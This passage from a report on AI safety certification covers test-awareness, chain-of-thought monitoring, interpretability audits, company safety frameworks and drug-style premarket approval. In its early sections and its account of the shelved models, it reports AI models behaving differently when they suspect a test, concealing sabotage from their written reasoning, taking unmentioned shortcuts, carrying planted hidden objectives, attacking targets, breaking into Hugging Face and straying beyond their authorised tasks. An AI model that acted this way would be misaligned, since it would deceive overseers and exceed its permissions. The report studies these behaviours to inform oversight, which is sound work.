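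Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings where companies use models. The tool will have to keep improving, because each of the three OpenAI models in the table was more likely than its predecessor to suspect a simulation.

### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning can expose things that the finished work conceals. UK AISI gave models a work history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging a task, and looked at the cases where they continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match what it presented to the user in 65% of those cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. The institute does not know why the models differ, but it would have had far more trouble noticing the mismatch without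 access to the reasoning.

An innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence. In the replays of the July incident, models considered possible harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, a reviewer looking for signs of malice would have found no thought about harm. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing its target was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that it could mislead a monitor that trusts the model's account.

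Training can make the reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts really did increase by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

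The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A decision-maker who wants to rely on a chain of thought therefore needs to know how the model was trained, which the developer already knows but an outside judge has to ask about.

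### Interpretability

Interpretability might avoid these problems because it does not depend on what a model writes. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept, such as deception, by comparing cases with and without the concept. They can then watch for the pattern during a test, or suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

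Anthropic has used both methods in its release assessments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising artificial scenarios, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that recognising the tests had improved its scores. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported that patterns associated with concealment were active during some misconduct by early versions of the model, even where the written reasoning left the intent unclear. Interpretability helped explain behaviour that staff had already noticed, but showing that a model has no unnoticed dangerous tendencies is much harder.

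Researchers can test how well an audit works by planting a problem and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, using interpretability along with other methods. The fourth team, which could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but it comes from four teams and one planted objective, and an objective that arose by accident in training might be harder to find.

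Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability research is unlikely to produce highly reliable safety guarantees for very capable models. Current methods capture only part of what happens inside a model, so a search that finds nothing may have missed the relevant part. Nanda still favours using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

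### Which claims can have a number

A developer can measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests, how often a filter misses them, or how often the model makes a serious mistake on a defined kind of task, as with the example model's 3,000 trials. Each measurement has a margin of error, and another tester can repeat it. The results apply only to those requests or tasks and to that version of the model with its safeguards.

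Nobody can yet do the same for a model's aims. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim it would act on only outside tests. Suppose also that a model with such an aim would pass the tests 95% of the time, and that a model without one would always pass. A pass should then lower the expert's estimate only to about 9.5%. If the tests caught half of such models, a pass would lower it to about 5%. With these better tests, a colleague who started at 1% would end at about 0.5%. No experiment has established which starting estimate is right, or how many such models the tests would catch.

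One of Anthropic's main claims in its 2025 pilot report was that its models lacked consistent dangerous goals. It supported this with an audit of the models' conduct, monitoring of their use, their limited ability to reason subtly about tests, and trials on models with deliberate flaws. It also discussed whether deception could have distorted this evidence. Readers can examine each argument, but no formula combines them into a probability, so whoever decides on the release has to judge whether together they are strong enough.

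A regulator could still set a numerical standard for the audit, such as requiring auditors to find nine out of ten planted flaws before it relied on their clean report about a new model. It would then have to judge how closely the planted flaws resembled the ones it feared.

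## Developer self-certification: company frameworks and their record

A developer that certifies its own model sets its own standard for what counts as safe enough, tests the model and decides for itself whether to release it. A developer with no standard can also test a model before release, but nobody can then check its decision against a stated rule. Under outside certification, another body decides whether the model is safe enough, even if the developer ran all the tests.

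American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. Frontier AI developers also certify their own models, but mostly against standards they write themselves in their safety frameworks. A few laws now attach duties to these frameworks.

### Three companies' frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still judging models by it in September 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

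| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | a public model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or a significantly riskier internal one; also a full report every 3–6 months | a frontier model meant for outside release, or an internal agent that substantially extends what models can do | regular tests, with an alarm level set below each capability threshold |
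| Evidence | capability and conduct tests, safeguards, and an argument about the remaining risk | one report on capabilities and one on safeguards | early-warning tests, then a safety case |
| Who gives the verdict | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | the chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | internal councils |
| Who can overrule it | the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case leans on competitors' risks | the board | no special body; Alphabet's board has its ordinary authority |
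| Who can change the thresholds | the board, after consulting the trust | company leadership, advised by the safety group | the company |

Anthropic sometimes assesses a model's risks after the model is already in use. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis, and staff may be working with the model throughout that period.

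The reports are long and build their arguments in steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, the model family being assessed.

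Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The company's policy requires such a review only if a model can automate AI research and the company has cut important material from the public version. Reviewers normally receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and they have 30 days to comment. They may publish their disagreements, which can damage Anthropic's reputation, but they can't stop a release.

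Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power: the officer approves releases, interprets the policy when its wording is unclear and proposes amendments to it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could create new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then cover development as well. The internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, the chief executive or a delegate makes it, and the board can reverse it. On paper, this gives OpenAI's board broader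 power over releases than Anthropic's policy gives its board, though OpenAI's board may be slow to use that power if it hears of a decision late.

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no confidence threshold for judging whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two members of the advisory group could read the same safeguards report, apply the framework faithfully and disagree about whether the model passes.

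OpenAI keeps a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains that the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the law's computing-power thresholds. A model can therefore fall under one framework and not the other.

Google DeepMind's method comes closest to the safety cases used in the nuclear industry. Its testers set a warning level below the real threshold, which gives the company time to prepare a response before a model reaches it. If a model does reach a threshold, Google writes the safety case itself and can make the model generally available only after an internal body finds the case adequate.

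Company frameworks can treat the same ability differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic still has no threshold for hacking, almost eight months after it kept Mythos Preview off the market because the model was too good at it. Whether a dangerous ability triggers a rule or only a discussion therefore depends on which dangers the company chose to include in its framework.

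### How the companies changed their rules

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI, the company had promised in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

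Two conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, the case that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

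Both promises also apply only to models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI capabilities progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the rate is a demanding test because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, better algorithms and more computing power together amount to a ninefold increase in a normal year. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

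On 8 July Anthropic decided that AI does not cross this test's threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, then AI that kept it at the usual pace would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without AI, but would not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic acceleration. This reading is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic's promises to delay and its duty to get an outside review both depend on it.

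Other amendments made the policy more exact. Since May, the policy has treated a model as crossing the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. The comparison is with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023 and would have to recruit the specialist. This fixed baseline keeps each new model from looking harmless merely because it is compared with the last one.

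Some changes came just before a rule would have applied. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on theft, from the attackers its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected it. The argument may be right, but readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if its security had already been good enough.

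Anthropic has also relaxed a testing deadline after missing it. Outsiders learned from the company's own report in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

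OpenAI made the main changes to its framework in April 2025, including removing persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Under the previous version, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's explanation that risks from persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

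In the same update, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far one adjustment can go, but they don't prevent a series of adjustments in which each company relaxes its safeguards because another has done so.

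Developers need some freedom to amend their rules, since they set the early thresholds before anyone had built the models those thresholds cover. But it can be hard to tell whether an amendment corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and recommends change logs that give reasons. Anthropic keeps a change log, which is why its amendments are so easy to criticise.

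### How the frameworks score

That assessment is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, published it in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

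Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that another company already uses, rather than from unsolved science.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who takes decisions and who checks them, where the imaginary company scored 75% against a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, a position that only Anthropic described in detail. Banks ordinarily have both, and an AI company could introduce them without any advance in AI testing. Even the imaginary company scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, and every real company scored below 25% on defining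 how much risk it would accept.

The scores measure what companies have promised on paper, so a careful company with a short framework can score worse than a careless one with a long framework. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They graded Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, so its 34% score is for a version no longer in force. The more lasting finding is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like a pause. Outsiders can't show that a company broke a commitment worded this way.

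### The White House accord

Six companies accepted some of the missing checks on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

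1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and deployment, including any hacking that its developer did not intend.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

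The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it, though it says some of its steps may later become law. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he planned to appoint someone to oversee it and suggested an oversight committee of about ten people. They also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other".

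None of the four layers concerns how much risk is acceptable. An auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with a lenient threshold can pass a strict audit. For the example model, the auditor would confirm that the developer ran 3,000 trials and applied its limit of 1 in 500, but would have no reason under the accord to ask why the limit was not 1 in 10,000.

### When developers held models back

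The day before the signing, OpenAI gave the best example so far of a developer rejecting its own model after safety tests. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

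The decision followed two months of trouble. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It had also recently disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as signs of growing risk. On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

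On the day news of the shelved model broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks) continues. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making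 future models more capable. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after their stock-market debut. If investors reward caution, self-certification is less fragile than its critics suppose, but one day's share price is weak evidence of this, and the markets might react differently to a year's delay.

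These cases show that developers sometimes hold back their own models, but not how often they release models they should have held back. Outsiders hear about the models a company holds back because it announces them, whereas a wrongly released model looks the same as a safe one until something goes wrong. The decisions to hold models back also depended on who was in charge at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's delays as voluntary first steps and asks for legislation that would cover other companies too.

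Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind such steps. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its competitors to meet the same standard. Mowshowitz replies that a company must race to stay in the lead, which makes others race too, and that even Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate".

### Late reports and staff doubts

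Outsiders can check a company's judgement only if it publishes its evidence in time, and several companies have not done so. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and described the release as experimental. It published the first safety information about the model some three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, about six weeks later.

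None of these delays is known to have led to a disaster. The companies' explanations matter more than the delays. Google and OpenAI each argued that its rules did not cover the release, and a developer that decides which models its rules cover can avoid an awkward report without breaking them.

Developers' own employees have the best view of unreleased models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal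 use only.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. The company also said that it might slow down or hold back, and it announced its pause six days later.

The report gives no number for the "many" worried employees, and it doesn't establish whether they are a majority or whether they are right. But they have seen evidence that the public has not. Anthropic's policy requires the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and gives staff several ways to report a breach. An employee who thinks the policy itself permits a dangerous release has no breach to report. The policy does protect the right of current and former staff to raise safety concerns in public, and the Axios article suggests that this kind of pressure can work faster than a formal complaint.

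### A limit that developers would share

Developers that hold back worry that their competitors won't. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the exact limit or what a developer must do to pass.

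To measure how close a model is to a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model real text one word (or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. For N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. At 1 in 5, the perplexity is 5. Stronger models usually score lower, so a limit on ability would be set as a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is also convenient, as a single number that a company can calculate with little computing power.

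Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after a model has learned to predict text, and can make it much better at hacking, for example, without improving its predictions. A company that had reached the floor could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning while the agreed measure hardly changed.

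Even with an imperfect measure, a shared limit would improve on the present arrangement in one way, because no developer could relax it alone when a model came close. The companies would have to agree on who judges whether a safeguard is adequate, since a common threshold does little if each developer certifies its own compliance.

### The example model

The frameworks would hardly apply to the example model, because they deal with catastrophes and its failures cost $1,000 each. The developer would test the model for dangers such as help with weapons, but would treat its everyday failures as a matter of product quality and choose its own limit for them.

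At 95% confidence, the 3,000 clean trials meet the developer's own limit of 1 in 500, so the model passes and goes on sale.

If two of those trials had failed, the developer could have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 475, narrowly missing its limit. It could then have repaired the model or run more trials. It could also have loosened the limit to 1 in 450 and released the model the same day, without asking the customers and bystanders who bear most of the harm from each failure.

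## Premarket approval: how it works and how it would apply to models

The developer of the example model could loosen its own limit and release the model the same day because nobody else had to agree. Under premarket approval, a public authority has to agree to the release first, after seeing the results of tests it required. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation", meaning a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the company must carry out. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.

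The required tests and the veto strengthen each other. Required tests mean the authority doesn't have to rely on whatever evidence the company chooses to send, and the veto keeps the company from ignoring bad results. A regulator also tends to demand more proof than a company would demand of itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the companies' tests account for most of the cost of approval, and the agency's own review for much less.

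Several weaker arrangements resemble premarket approval. Registration puts a model or company on an official list. Notification means the company tells the authority its plan and can then go ahead without an answer. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, developers of the largest models similarly had to report certain test results, but officials could not use them to stop a release. A company licence, such as a bank's, covers the firm, which can then launch products without a separate decision on each. Certification is a statement that a product meets a standard, and a private body or even the manufacturer may issue it. But these terms are not always used this way. When the US Federal Aviation Administration "certifies" a new type of aircraft, it is giving premarket approval, because the manufacturer may not sell the design until the agency has accepted the test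 results.

### How a medicine reaches the American market

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without showing anyone that it was safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, describes how one firm launched a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could start selling. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days, required proof that a drug works, and no longer let companies sell a drug just because the agency had not objected.

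Today a company starts with laboratory and animal studies. Before giving the drug to people, it must send the FDA those results and a plan for the trials. It can begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trials on hold. They normally have three phases:

1. Phase I looks for toxic effects and a tolerable dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers.
2. Phase II gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
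3. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in several thousand patients.

The company and the FDA agree on end points, the outcomes that will determine whether a trial has succeeded. An end point may be a surrogate, such as a smaller tumour, which doctors can measure years before they know whether patients live longer.

The company then submits an application containing all its results. FDA experts have six to ten months to review it, and may inspect the company's records and facilities. By law, the company must show that the drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would let qualified experts fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA has traditionally looked for two successful trials, though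 since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

Congress set no numerical limit on risk. The FDA weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, so it may accept side effects in a cancer treatment that it would not accept in a headache pill. The company bears the burden of proof, and the agency must refuse an application that doesn't contain enough information to show the drug is safe.

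Approval still leaves a good deal unknown about a drug. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a fatal reaction, the true rate of fatal reactions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval and often asks for further studies. Companies are slow to finish these studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 study commitments.

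The FDA can withdraw its approval after offering the company a hearing, but companies carry out almost all drug recalls voluntarily. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a workshop of medicine and AI experts, finds that the agency has much less power once a drug is on sale. Before approval, a company needs the FDA's permission to earn anything from the drug, so it has a strong reason to cooperate.

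### Two gates for a frontier model

*Certified Safe* applies this kind of procedure to AI, borrowing mainly from aircraft certification. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the US Department of Energy. A developer planning to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would need the agency's permission before training and again before deployment.

At the first gate, the developer would describe the model, its training timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. The agency would check that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The main reason for a gate this early is that someone could steal the model's weights, even if the agency would never approve its release. But there would be no model to test yet, so the agency would judge forecasts and security plans.

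During training, the agency would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would verify the results. If the agency was satisfied, it would state who could use the model, under what conditions and with what continuing safeguards.

| Decision | A medicine in the United States | A frontier model under *Certified Safe* |
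|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Congress covers new drugs in general | a limit on computing power, with room for exceptions |
| Threshold | Congress sets a general standard; the FDA weighs benefits and harms | the agency lists requirements for each model |
| Evidence | the company runs trials, with end points agreed with the FDA | the developer plans and runs experiments; the agency verifies them |
| Verdict | the FDA | the agency, before training and before deployment |
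| Withdrawal | the FDA can order it, but companies usually act first | the agency can order a recall |

*Certified Safe* argues that any regulator able to force a recall would in effect be an approval regulator, because it would also control releases. That is roughly true of a hosted model but not of published weights, which nobody can recall. Also, a regulator ordering a recall usually has to show that the product is dangerous, whereas a developer seeking approval has to show that its model is safe.

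The proposal identifies five main difficulties:

1. A developer might deploy a model without permission, for example inside its own company.
2. The agency needs a list of requirements that is specific, testable and complete enough to show that a model is ready for deployment.
3. Somebody has to design experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.
4. Computing power may be a poor guide to danger. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights, but by late 2023 a model with 7 billion could beat it on a standard test.
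5. The process might slow American developers down.

Designing the experiments may be the hardest of these, since nobody yet has a test that reliably rules out harmful aims. Delay has also become a bigger problem since the proposal appeared. *Certified Safe* assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released a successor by June, while a review of six to ten months would have ended between October 2026 and February 2027. An AI agency would have to review models much faster than the FDA reviews drugs, perhaps by starting during training, as *Certified Safe* suggests.

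A government could also introduce approval in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, such as a safety case, and eventually they might need permission to start training. Officials would then have seen many training plans before they had to approve or reject one. *Certified Safe* allows a government to start instead with approval before deployment and add approval before training once theft becomes a greater concern.

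### Where models differ from medicines

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's methods would transfer easily to AI models. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the agency's drug regulation. Drug approval works partly because a molecule stays the same after approval, so the regulator knows what the product is. After a model is approved, its developer can retrain it, a customer can connect it to new tools, and anyone can remove its safeguards if the weights are published. If each change counts as a new product, the agency will receive more applications than it can review. If the agency ignores changes, the public may end up using a dangerous version of a model that was safe when it was approved.

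The same problem makes evidence harder to combine. Researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who take the same drug, but an incident involving a model with one set of tools may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves with another set.

An unreleased model can also be dangerous, because someone could steal it, or it could do damage while its developer is using it internally. Unreleased drugs usually don't pose this danger, since there is little risk that anyone will steal and use a drug that failed its trials. This supports *Certified Safe*'s case for requiring approval before training, but that requirement means the agency has to supervise research as well as products.

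A deeper problem is that the risks of AI models are harder to test for than those of drugs. Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can cause harm and can estimate how often each happens. They know to check for liver damage, for instance, and have established ways to measure it. With AI, experts often can't assign probabilities to the dangers they know about, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis failed to reveal the danger because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

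This uncertainty affects self-certification too, but it is a particular problem for an agency that must approve or refuse each model. The agency can never approve anything if it insists on proof that no unknown danger exists, but if it requires tests only for known dangers, the public may take its approval to mean more than it does. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

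The agency would also need to know what developers were doing. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send regulators detailed figures every quarter. No comparable system exists for AI developers, though the largest now publish long risk reports. Companies that build products on another company's model may change its risks without having the information or staff to test it properly. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules. Large training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators could help a regulator detect them, but detection becomes harder as developers learn to train capable models with less.

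### What a regulator could still take from medicines

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the conditions needed for approval of AI may not exist yet, but that governments can help create them. In 1906, the federal government began policing drugs already on sale, but companies didn't need its permission to sell new ones until 1938. Methods of testing drugs improved alongside the law. Reporting rules for AI could similarly give regulators a record of what goes wrong, and better tests could turn some of those failures into agreed end points.

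A surrogate end point might be useful for rare disasters such as biological attacks. An agency could measure how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work, though the trial with 153 beginners was too small to give a clear answer.

Countries might also learn from one another without all weakening their rules. European regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA did, but they moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter. However, Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious objection to learning gradually, which is that the first AI disaster might be too severe to recover from. The 1937 poisoning killed more than 100 people and led to better rules within a year, but a society might not get the chance to improve its rules after a much larger catastrophe.

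AI Now would apply FDA-style rules mainly to particular uses of AI. A regulator can assess whether a program helps doctors diagnose a disease, because the task and the patients are known, but it can't easily do this for a general-purpose model whose full range of uses is unknown. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for general-purpose models. AI Now would still require developers to document these models and their training data clearly, so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

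The FDA also requires evidence of benefit, which AI safety rules tend to neglect. AI Now argues that without this evidence, nobody can judge whether a product's benefits justify its risks. Applying the requirement to a frontier model would be difficult because its benefits, like its dangers, are so varied.

According to AI Now, the FDA also generated much of what the public knows about drugs by requiring companies to study their products before selling them. A licensing agency for AI could similarly add to what the public knows about models, even those it approved easily.

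Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. The fees give the FDA the staff it needs, but the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it regulates. This arrangement could be riskier in AI, where a handful of developers might supply most of the fees.

### Attempts to introduce approval in Washington

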